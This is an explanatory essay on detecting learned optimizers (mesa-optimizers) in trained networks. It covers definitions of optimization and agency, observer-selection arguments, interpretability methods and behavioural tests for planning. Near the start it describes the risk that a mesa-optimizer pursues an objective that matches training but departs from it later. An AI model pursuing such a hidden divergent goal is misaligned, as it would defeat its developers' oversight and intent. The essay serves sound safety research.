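# Recognizing a learned optimizer from outside a trained network

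## Why repeated training runs need a test for optimizers

A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained neural network that itself runs an optimization process. A neural network is essentially a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts them automatically. An engineer picks an objective, which measures how well the network does some task, and a learning algorithm that improves the score. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, computes which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network will follow. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

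Training might leave the network with a collection of heuristics, learned rules that map features of the present situation straight to an action, or with a procedure that generates several possible plans, works out where each one leads and picks the best. In the second case there would be two optimizers, which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The base optimizer is the training process that adjusts the weights. The mesa-optimizer is the trained network, if it does some optimizing of its own (researchers still dispute what exactly qualifies). The paper focuses on safety, because a mesa-optimizer could appear without any programmer intending it and could pursue an objective that matches the training objective during training but departs from it later.

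People who want to know how often training produces a learned optimizer have often started with humans, the case they know best.

### Evolution and the human planner

Natural selection is a search process without a designer. Variants that leave more descendants become more common, and over many generations this can build elaborate organisms. According to Hubinger and colleagues, most organisms, such as plants, carry out heuristics that selection has already filtered. Humans also search for solutions themselves. A person planning a journey thinks of a few routes, compares the likely delays and chooses one, and the route isn't encoded in any gene. In machine learning terms, evolution was the base optimizer and the brain is the mesa-optimizer. Their objectives can differ, as when someone decides not to have children.

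Hubinger and colleagues claimed little for this comparison, calling it an evocative analogy and, "to some extent, an existence proof". An existence proof shows that something can happen, but not whether it happens in nearly every run of a process or in one run out of a trillion. Anyone forecasting the results of training would want to know that frequency.

One objection to the analogy between evolution and AI training is that the two work too differently for either to be a guide to the other. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that an animal learns an enormous amount in its lifetime, almost all of which is lost when it dies, and that nobody trains AI systems that way. The essay recommends relying on evidence from current AI development. That may be right, but there is also a difficulty about who is in a position to observe the outcome, and it would remain even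 if the two processes were identical.

### The observer-selection objection

This section draws mainly on *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), which examines a related argument. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others, had argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers should be able to do so before very long. The argument assumes that if evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not extremely hard for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom asked whether our own existence supports that premise, and compared two hypotheses. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level minds, and such minds evolve on most planets with life. Under "Hard Intelligence", they evolve on only one living planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

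The same reasoning applies to planners, because anyone who asks where planners come from is one. Suppose the universe is large enough that, even on the hard hypothesis, evolution produces a planner on at least one planet. Planets without planners have nobody to ask the question. So everyone who asks will find that evolution produced a planner on their own planet, whether or not the hard hypothesis is true. Given that someone is asking, the observation has probability 1 under both hypotheses.

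By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Similarly, a survey of only lottery winners will find that everyone surveyed won, whatever their chance of winning was.

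That conclusion depends on an assumption about how to reason from one's own existence, and people disagree about which assumption is right. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading candidates with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each alone in a numbered room. What should one of these people believe about how the coin landed?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as "humans". Before seeing the room number, a person has learned nothing, since everyone exists in a room under either outcome, so heads and tails remain equally likely. If the number is then ten or lower, heads becomes much more probable (100/101), because everyone in the heads world would see a low number, compared with only 1% of people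 in the tails world. Knowing only that we evolved is like not yet having seen the room number, so with a reference class like "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings", SSA gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, one should favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. Someone who accepts it thinks tails is a hundred times more likely than heads before looking at the number. Applied to evolution, it multiplies the odds in favor of Non-hard Intelligence by about 10<sup>1000</sup>, enough to outweigh any biological evidence anyone could collect. Shulman and Bostrom concede that some readers will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion on nearly a priori grounds. I think most would, because the bare fact that humans evolved is strong evidence here almost entirely because of the assumption about observers.

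Under SSA, we can make progress only by using facts that our existence does not guarantee. Our existence requires each necessary step to have happened once among our ancestors, but not that anything similar happened elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory and tool use independently, which is evidence against those abilities being wildly improbable once a nervous system exists. But that ancestor already had a nervous system, which evolved only once on Earth, so an earlier step may still have required enormous luck.

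The timing of events is a second, less settled source of evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that human-level intelligence took a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime to appear, which would be an odd coincidence unless its evolution typically takes far longer than planets last. He attributed that long typical time to a small number of very improbable "hard steps". Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose an alternative with no hard steps, in which the Earth's surface was unfit for animals like us for most of its history and we arrived roughly when conditions allowed. They don't claim to have refuted Carter, and specialists still disagree about whether our origin was a fluke or close to what we should have expected.

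### Why a training run escapes the objection

An experimenter who trains a network exists before the run begins and will still exist if the network learns only a collection of heuristics. The experimenter can therefore count the runs that fail to produce an optimizer. Evidence from a process whose outcome does not determine whether the observer exists is called third-person evidence.

If nine in ten training runs produce an optimizer under one hypothesis and one in a hundred do under another, a single run that produces an optimizer favors the first hypothesis by 90 to 1. A run that fails to produce one favors the second by about 10 to 1. Under SSA, our own evolutionary history favors neither hypothesis.

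Biologists already do something similar with evolution. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) describes a long-running experiment in which one of twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which the bacteria had not previously used as food. The one-in-twelve rate is informative because the researchers could also observe the eleven populations that did not evolve the trait. If observers could exist only in flasks where the trait had appeared, and could see only their own flask, each would have recorded a success rate of one out of one.

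Researchers can repeat a training run with the same settings but a different seed, the random starting numbers that make one run differ from another. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained language models of five sizes with nine new seeds each, which made fifty runs when combined with the five existing models. The seed determined the initial weights and the order of the training data. Most runs developed in much the same way, and researchers could identify the few outliers by comparing them with the ordinary runs.

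Selection can return if a laboratory publishes only the networks in which it found something interesting. Its readers are then in much the same position as the winners in the lottery survey. The laboratory can fix this reporting fault by publishing every run.

### What the experimenter has to judge

A microbiologist can test whether a microbe grows on citrate, and a language model can be scored on a standard test. It is much harder to establish whether a network is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues hold that this depends on the algorithm inside a system, and that input-output behavior does not settle it. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but optimizes nothing; the person who designed it did the optimizing. A network that plays good chess might examine future positions, or it might have learned a very large number of good rules of thumb. Until someone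 has determined which, the run can't be counted as a success or a failure.

To decide whether a trained network contains an optimizer, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. In a language model, an activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position in the text (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every input, so a plan for the present situation would have to show up in the activations.

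A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one chosen piece of information from a network's activations. They collect activations for many inputs with known labels, train a simple classifier on them, and test it on inputs left out of training (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). Good accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

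To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to interfere with its computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some of the activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome" and one about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". If copying a single activation from the Eiffel Tower run makes the model place the Colosseum in Paris, that activation was enough to change the answer.

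Ablation is a blunter method, in which researchers switch off part of a network and measure how much worse the output gets. They can do this by replacing that part's output with zeros, its average value or values from other inputs, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work in which this choice affects the result. The same paper cites studies of transformers, the design behind most language models, in which many parts could be removed with little effect on the output. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a part was doing nothing, since other parts may have compensated for its removal.

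### Two ways to be wrong

A test for optimizers gives a false negative when it misses a real optimizer and a false positive when it detects one that isn't there. Sensitivity is the share of networks with an optimizer that the test detects. Specificity is the share of networks without one that it correctly identifies as having none.

The rapid COVID-19 test is a familiar example. Cochrane's *How accurate are rapid antigen tests for diagnosing COVID-19?* pooled studies of people without symptoms and found an average sensitivity of 55% and an average specificity of 99.5%, meaning that the tests detected just over half of infections and rarely gave a positive result to someone who wasn't infected. The review then considers 10,000 people with no symptoms and no known exposure, 50 of whom have the virus. About 67 people test positive, but 40 of them are not infected, and 24 infected people test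 negative. Most of the positive results are wrong despite the high specificity because there are so many more uninfected people than infected ones.

These percentages depend on a better method for establishing who is really infected, and the choice of that method can change them a great deal. *SARS-CoV-2 Viral Shedding and Rapid Antigen Test Performance* reports on 236 infected people who took daily swabs at home. The home test's sensitivity was 47% when judged against RT-PCR, a laboratory method that also picks up leftover fragments of virus, and 80% when judged against viral culture, which detects only virus that can still replicate. No comparable method exists for establishing whether a network produced by ordinary training contains a learned optimizer, and researchers have yet to agree on what one would have to detect.

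## What counts as an optimizer

### Searching for options that score well

Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of options, such as possible outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches through possible weights for a network and has a formula for scoring them. Software that plans a delivery route by comparing alternatives also meets it. Engineers can also build search into a neural network, as in TreeQN, a game-playing network that examines a tree of possible futures to estimate the value of each action. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar procedure without anyone building it in.

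The bottle cap is not an optimizer because it runs no procedure of this kind. Someone could still describe it, like nearly anything, as pursuing a goal. Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioral objective" for the objective a system appears to pursue, judging by its behavior, and the cap's might be just to behave like a bottle cap. It always achieves this objective, but knowing that isn't useful. An ordinary image classifier is more like the cap than the route planner. Training has optimized it to make few mistakes, but it generally labels a photograph without searching for anything.

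Evan Hubinger explained the reasons for this definition on the podcast AXRP. When a system picks its output from a large set of options, the criterion it uses strongly influences the result, so the criterion is worth knowing. The definition also makes it possible to ask how often training will produce an optimizer. Two networks can behave identically throughout training, one by searching and the other by using a collection of heuristics, and then behave very differently in new conditions. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favor some internal procedures over others that would score equally well. Hubinger expects these biases to favor search because it is fairly simple and works in many situations. But nobody can estimate how simple an optimizer is without first describing how it works inside. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient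 descent mostly selects for behavior and that researchers know little about networks' internals, so it might be easier to predict that training will produce something that behaves like an optimizer. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent mostly selects for behavior, but answered that nobody can tell the two networks apart by their behavior in training.

The definition may be too narrow, and may even exclude humans. People rarely list and score their options before walking around a puddle or answering a greeting. When they do compare options, they usually compare the few that come to mind out of habit, and it isn't clear that the brain contains an explicit objective for scoring them. If "explicit" means that a researcher could easily read out the objective, then humans, the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, probably fail the test for most of what they do. One can reply that people do sometimes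 deliberate, and that an objective stored in the connections between neurons still counts as represented, though the second reply stretches the word "explicit" a good deal.

A practical objection is that systems can cause the same trouble without any search. A small network that has learned to move toward the nearest key might go on collecting keys where they are useless, and knowing that it followed a simple rule would not help its owners. Hubinger and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

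Search can also be hard to separate from heuristics. An experienced driver may take the quickest way across town without comparing any routes, because years of comparing routes have taught her which turns to take. On a difficult day she might compare two routes for part of the way and rely on habit for the rest. Neural networks could mix search and heuristics in a similar way. A textbook search algorithm repeats the same step many times, whereas many networks pass an input through each layer only once. Such a network would need a separate copy of the step in every layer, and good heuristics would probably be a better use of the space. If so, the network would contain fragments of search mixed with heuristics, and researchers would find no separate optimizer module in it and no moment in training at which it became an optimizer.

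This is more a forecast about networks than a definition. If it is right, a yes or no is a poor answer to "does this network contain an optimizer?" The forecast is less convincing for networks that reuse their layers. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies one that plays a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move. A language model that writes out its reasoning also reruns its layers for every word.

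### Judging a system by what it achieves

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) proposes splitting the idea of an optimizer in two. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and output only the best. A control process gets a single attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which corrects its course using its sensors but can't go back and try a different path. The definition by Hubinger and colleagues covers selection and leaves out control. Demski doubted this choice because it excludes capable systems such as plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated environments without any apparent internal target. A chess program is in both categories, because it chooses each move by selection but controls its side of a game in which it can't take moves back.

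The line between selection and control is blurry, as Demski admitted after trying several ways to draw it. One was to say that only the final answer matters in selection, while every intermediate result matters in control. But evolution is a selection process, and its intermediate results seem to matter too. Demski came to suspect that selection and control are partly two ways of analyzing the same system. The distinction is still useful for examining a trained network, because a claim about control concerns how well the network performs, whatever happens inside it, while a claim about selection concerns the procedure it uses.

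Two commenters on the essay disagreed about whether selection implies success at control. One thought that anything with an internal search would also look like an optimizer from outside. The other pointed out that a search depends on the system's model of the world, so a system with a wrong model may search thoroughly and achieve nothing. An observer who relied on results would not recognize such a system as an optimizer.

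Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The definition doesn't require internal search. Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero at the right answer. If someone changes the guess to 1.9 while the program is running, the program still reaches 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. A crew building a house is also part of an optimizing system, because the crew would rebuild a wall that someone removed overnight. Moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest.

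The bottle cap fails here too, this time because the target set is no smaller than the set of starting points. Water inside the bottle stays inside, but water outside has no tendency to go back in. A ball in a valley does qualify, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley and does so again after a push. Flint accepts this because he treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball with a robot that lifts it over obstacles can recover from many more disturbances than the ball alone.

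Others find this too broad. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theoretical paper about agency, objects to a wide range of accounts that count a system as an agent if it keeps returning to a preferred state. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behavior, and if they all count as agents, the concept no longer distinguishes much. Flint's definition also has trouble with a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in one step. The program seems to optimize, but it doesn't approach the answer gradually, so no one can disturb it along the way.

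The main difficulty in applying Flint's definition to a neural network is that it covers the whole system, including the network's surroundings. Flint thinks it is often a mistake to ask which part of a system is doing the optimizing. A tree that loses a branch grows back toward its full size, but no part of it optimizes while another part gets optimized. A person trying to make money needs a liver, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is optimizing for money. That view is reasonable for trees and livers, but an experimenter counting training runs wants to decide whether the network itself is an optimizer. As a partial substitute, Flint suggests checking whether a microscopic change to the system would redirect it to a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make a robot carry a vase somewhere else, but no tiny change will make a ball in a valley roll to a different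 place.

### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents rather than optimizers, but the question is nearly the same. Under its definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. The definition is meant to exclude things that produce a good result by accident. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

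In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses left or right. The squares are icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and slips the other way the rest. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice, the two probabilities swap and the mouse starts choosing left. It would also choose left if the cheese were still on the right 90% of the time but the ice made the mouse slip the wrong way 75% of the time, because aiming left would then usually carry it right.

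Kenton and colleagues also check why the choice changes. They cut the link between the choice and the outcome, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it chooses. A mouse that chose for the sake of the cheese would then stop changing its choice when the cheese moved. If its choice still changed, something other than the consequences would be causing the change.

Under this definition, a trained network may not be an agent even when the process that trained it is. If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most products of reinforcement learning,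 which uses rewards to train a system. The finished policy is frozen and generally isn't an agent, but the training process is. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. The definition is less helpful for identifying which training runs produced an optimizer, because nearly every successful run would count if the training process were included, whatever sort of network came out.

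The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. If the model leaves out what an agent ultimately values, the procedure will wrongly identify a cause of it as the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and objectives correctly, but only under certain assumptions. One is that agents always make the best available choice, which learned networks often fail to do.

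### Plans, look-ahead and search

Part of the disagreement is about how much planning a system has to do to count as an optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan from a search. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A driver following printed directions has a plan but may not be working anything out. Look-ahead goes further by using future moves to choose the present one. A driver who changes lanes now because the turn after next is on the left is looking ahead, though along only one route. A search compares several complete or partial plans and picks the one with the highest value. A network could therefore have a plan without searching for it, or look ahead without comparing alternatives.

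Taufeeque and colleagues say a network has a plan only if a simple probe can read its future actions from its present state, and altering that state changes the later actions in the way the probe indicates. To count as searching, a network must represent competing plans and select among them, though it may evaluate them with heuristics or a partial model of the world. They found strong evidence of a plan in their Sokoban network but very little evidence of search.

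Research on language models faces a similar problem, with the added difficulty that a model's actions are words (strictly, tokens, which are words or pieces of words output one at a time). *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes a weaker notion of planning, in which a probe can find information about a future word in the activations, from a stricter one, in which activation patching shows that this information affects what the model writes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that, beyond being found, an internal representation of the planned word must cause the model both to output that word later and to write a context in which it fits. For example, if a model is heading for "owl", its representation of "owl" should help cause it to write "an" instead of "a". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires an internal feature that both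 encodes a future word and influences the words before it.

A model could meet all of these conditions while considering only one word and no alternatives, so in the terms used above they establish look-ahead at most. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) instead builds the requirement into the task. A model must choose the first step toward a target in a diagram whose branches all have the same length and structure, so nothing near the start reveals the answer. To succeed, the model must connect information across several steps. It doesn't have to compare branches, though, because it could also find the answer by tracing the path back from the target.

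### Four simple systems

The definitions are easiest to compare on four systems whose workings nobody disputes. The first is a thermostat. The second is a table listing a good move for every possible chess position, which is far too large to build. The third is a chess program that examines a tree of possible continuations and plays the most promising move. The fourth is a controller that learns within an episode, meaning a single run of its task. It faces two slot machines with unknown payouts and shifts toward whichever has been paying better, though its program never changes. The verdicts below follow from the definitions, but the people who proposed the definitions gave only some of these verdicts themselves.

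| Definition | Thermostat | Chess look-up table | Tree-search chess program | Controller that learns within an episode | What an observer has to examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search with an explicit objective (selection) | No | No | Yes | Depends on how it learns | Internals |
| Good results by control, whatever the method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Behavior |
| Movement to a small target set despite disturbance | Yes, together with the room | Yes, together with the game | Yes, together with the game | Yes, if it reliably finds the better machine | Behavior, with disturbances |
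| Change of policy when actions have other effects | No, unless its designers are included | No, unless its makers are included | Only if it receives the new rules | Yes, if each pull counts as a separate decision | Behavior, in experiments that change the effects |
| A plan that the system represents and uses | No | No | Yes, if it keeps its best line between moves | Not necessarily | Both |
| Degree of search, possibly mixed with heuristics | Almost none | None during play | High | Low to moderate | Both |

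The look-up table and the tree-search program are the most awkward pair. If someone fills in the table by running the program once on every position, the two will always play the same moves, yet only the program is an optimizer by the 2019 definition. The search took place when someone made the table, just as the designer of the bottle cap did the optimizing. Under a definition based on results, this difference doesn't matter. Flint wouldn't call a table on a shelf an optimizing system, but once it is connected to a game, the pieces move toward a won position from many starting points, even if someone shifts a few of them during play.

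The tree-search program can fail a test that the slot-machine controller passes. If the rules of chess change so that knights move differently, a program with the old rules built in will keep searching through lines of play that are no longer possible. The controller could adapt without any search, by following the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss", and would respond within a few pulls if somebody swapped the two machines. So a system that is an optimizer in one sense may or may not be one in the other.

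Whether the controller qualifies depends on how we define its policy. If its policy is the way it currently chooses between machines, the policy changes as it learns. If its policy is the fixed rule that turns the whole history of wins and losses into a choice, the policy never changes, just as the thermostat's doesn't. Kenton and colleagues say that how finely one divides a system into variables can affect whether their method finds an agent. The 2019 definition is also hard to apply here. A version of the controller that stores an estimated payout for each machine and picks the machine with the higher estimate has options, scores and a selection, but many people would hesitate to call a comparison of two stored numbers a search.

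These differences affect how many training runs count as producing an optimizer. If fifty trained chess networks all play well, all fifty are optimizers by the standards based only on results, but by the 2019 definition the number could be anywhere from zero to fifty.

### Attempts since 2025 to settle the term

Some recent authors treat the term as clear enough to use. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) presents a Sokoban network as proof that "agentic" mesa-optimizers exist, citing its internal planning process and a learned value function, which estimates how well things are going. It excludes transformers that fit a line to examples in their input, because reducing error this way isn't agentic behavior. That exclusion depends on the word "agentic", which the 2019 definition doesn't require. Taufeeque and colleagues had reported, with low confidence, that the same type of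 network does not search by generating several plans and choosing among them. If they are right, it can be a mesa-optimizer only under a looser definition than the 2019 one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) stays closer to the original definition and contrasts searching for a good answer with memorizing an output for each situation.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives much less reason to expect a single answer. It argues that nearly any system with inputs and outputs can be described as having a goal. A rock might have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it's a rock. The paper argues that deciding whether a goal is meaningful requires further commitments, which it calls a reference frame, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. The table supports a milder claim. Once people have chosen a definition, the boundary of the system and what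 counts as its policy, most of the verdicts are straightforward. People disagree mainly about those choices, some of which are more useful than others for a given purpose.

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, tries to measure the degree to which a network is a mesa-optimizer instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. The measure is how close the network comes to an ideal agentic objective, which balances curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity involves reducing prediction errors, and empowerment is the amount of control that a system's actions give it over what happens next. This gives detection a definite target, but it may not be the right one. A chess program that learns nothing from its games would presumably show little curiosity, and so fall short of the ideal, even though it searches before every move.

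*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes only a condition that every agent must meet, though some non-agents may meet it too. It argues that behavior alone can't show whether a system is an agent, partly because outside constraints can stop a system from acting. A brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body can't carry out its intentions. A thermostat, by contrast, does something useful but has no internal process for evaluating alternatives.

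The research group Dovetail still lists the definition of optimization among its core open problems. Its page *Defining optimization* points out that a formal definition could settle in principle whether a system is optimizing without giving us a practical way to check. The group is therefore also looking for workable tests, which may have to rely on approximations or on assumptions about the system.

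## What behavior alone can establish

Behavioral tests are the easiest way to look for a learned optimizer, because an experimenter only has to run the network and record what it does. The same test is also easy to repeat on every network from a large set of training runs. Psychologists have long had to study animals and people this way, and some of the tests researchers now use on neural networks come from psychology.

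### The two-step task

Neuroscientists introduced the two-step task in 2011 to tell planning apart from habit. A model-free chooser tracks how much reward has followed each action and repeats the rewarded ones, without predicting what each action will lead to. A model-based chooser uses a model of the world to predict where each action leads, and picks the one it expects to turn out best.

In a simplified version of the task, each trial starts with a choice between actions A and B. Action A leads to room 1 80% of the time, and action B leads to room 2 80% of the time. These transitions are called common, and the remaining 20%, which lead to the other room, are called rare. Each room gives a reward with some probability, and occasionally the rooms swap which one is more likely to give a reward.

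Suppose a chooser picks A, lands in room 2 through a rare transition, and gets a reward. Suppose also that it had valued everything at 0.5, and that it moves an estimate 40% of the way toward each new result (1 for a reward, 0 for none). A model-free chooser credits the action, so A rises to 0.7 while B stays at 0.5, and it will tend to repeat A. A model-based chooser credits the room. Room 2 rises to 0.7, room 1 stays at 0.5, and the two actions are now worth:

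A: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54

B: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66

After choosing A and getting a reward in room 2, the model-based chooser will tend to switch to B, which usually leads to that room. If room 2 had given no reward, the model-based chooser would have stayed with A, and the model-free one would have moved away from it.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) gave the two-step task to recurrent networks, whose internal state carries over from one step to the next. They trained the networks with a model-free algorithm, then froze the weights and tested the networks. In eight training runs with different seeds, the choices followed the model-based pattern. Because the weights no longer changed, the training algorithm could not have been adjusting the choices in response to rewards, so the networks must have learned their own procedure for learning from rewards. *Using cognitive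 psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) took GPT-3's choices in the same task as a sign of deliberate, model-based learning.

This pattern is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because strategies that never predict the result of an action can also produce it. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated two of them. "Reward-as-cue" follows four fixed rules, choosing A after a reward in room 1 or no reward in room 2, and B after a reward in room 2 or no reward in room 1. "Latent-state" continually estimates which room is currently better and picks the action that goes with that room. It earned about as much reward as a real planner. Akam and colleagues could tell latent-state from the planner by checking which model fitted the choices better, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, and people doing the original task typically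 complete about 200 trials.

Wang and colleagues knew about this problem. They could rule out reward-as-cue, because it responds only to the latest trial and their networks also responded to earlier ones, but they could not rule out the latent-state strategy. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Li (2022) compares the action probabilities of similar networks with the predictions of a latent-state model and a planning model. Only the latent-state model matched the networks from trial to trial, and more training brought them closer to the latent-state strategy. So a well-known case of a network apparently learning to plan may not involve planning. The older reading persists in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which examines a language model of human choices and includes evaluation through an internal model of the transitions in its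 list of what the task requires.

A planner can also fail the test. If it updates its estimates of the transitions very quickly, a single rare transition will lead it to treat A as now leading to room 2, and it will repeat A just as a model-free chooser would. Training might also give a network no advantage for planning. On the original task, which has 70% common transitions and a second choice in each room, Akam and colleagues found that a well-tuned planner won a reward on 55.7% of trials and a model-free chooser on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found that planning did not improve accuracy on that task. In the simplified version, the planner won a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free chooser on 59.4%, so training on that version would at least reward planning.

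### Changing what the actions lead to

An experimenter can apply Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent directly by changing what a system's actions lead to. Psychologists have an older version of this test, called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to press two levers for two flavors of food, make one flavor unpleasant by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and then let the animal press again without delivering any food. An animal that presses to get the food will now avoid the lever that delivered the unpleasant flavor. The food must be withheld because an animal pressing out of habit could otherwise learn to avoid that lever by receiving the unpleasant food.

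In the two-step task, the experimenter can occasionally reverse the transitions so that A usually leads to room 2, as *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* did. Knowing which room gave the last reward is then not enough to choose an action, and both imitation strategies fail in their simple forms. A more elaborate strategy would still work, because there are only four situations (either room may be better, and the transitions may run either way), and a network with enough training could learn to recognize each one and respond with a fixed choice.

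Wang and colleagues designed a harder test. Their network had to make five moves through a map of 32 places, with two possible moves from each place. One place was worth 5 points, ten were worth 1, and the other 21 were worth −1. The experimenters shuffled these values for every episode and showed the network the new arrangement. There are over a billion arrangements, far more than the network could have seen in training, but it scored close to the maximum on new ones. It beat both a program that headed straight for the biggest prize and one using the "successor representation", which values a place according to the places that usually follow it.

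This is much better evidence of planning than the two-step result, because the network adapted to new payoffs before experiencing them. But the map never changed, so training could have built the useful routes into the weights. If it did, we can't tell from the scores whether the network adds up the points along each route and picks the highest total, which would be a search, or applies a learned formula that gives nearly the same answers.

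Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the grid had no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 3% of its moves in that grid were not optimal, and three quarters of those went toward the key.

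The drop from 100% to 17% shows that the model's behavior depended heavily on whether the key was useful, but a model that doesn't plan could produce the same drop by following the rule "fetch the key if the map shows a door". The 17% might come from a habit of collecting keys or from a planner that makes occasional mistakes. Another grid had two equally short routes, one of which included a useless key, and the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. A perfect planner would be indifferent between those routes, so a preference for the key would not be evidence against planning.

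An optimizer can fail this kind of test completely if it has no information about the change, as the chess program does when it keeps searching under the old rules for knights.

### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behavior. Their score measures how much it helps. They take a possible goal and write down how a chooser with that goal would behave at every level of competence, from random to perfect. They then find the level that best predicts the system's actual choices and compare its predictions with random guesses. For a single decision with *n* options:

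score = max over β of the average of [log *p*<sub>β</sub>(choice) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *p*<sub>β</sub>(choice) is the probability the model assigns to the choice the system made. Each option's probability is proportional to *e*<sup>β × expected payoff</sup>. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the option with the highest expected payoff becomes nearly certain. For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

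In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The cheese is worth +1 and its absence −1. With β = log 2, the odds of going toward the cheese are 2 to ½, or 4 to 1, which matches the mouse's 80% rate. The average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

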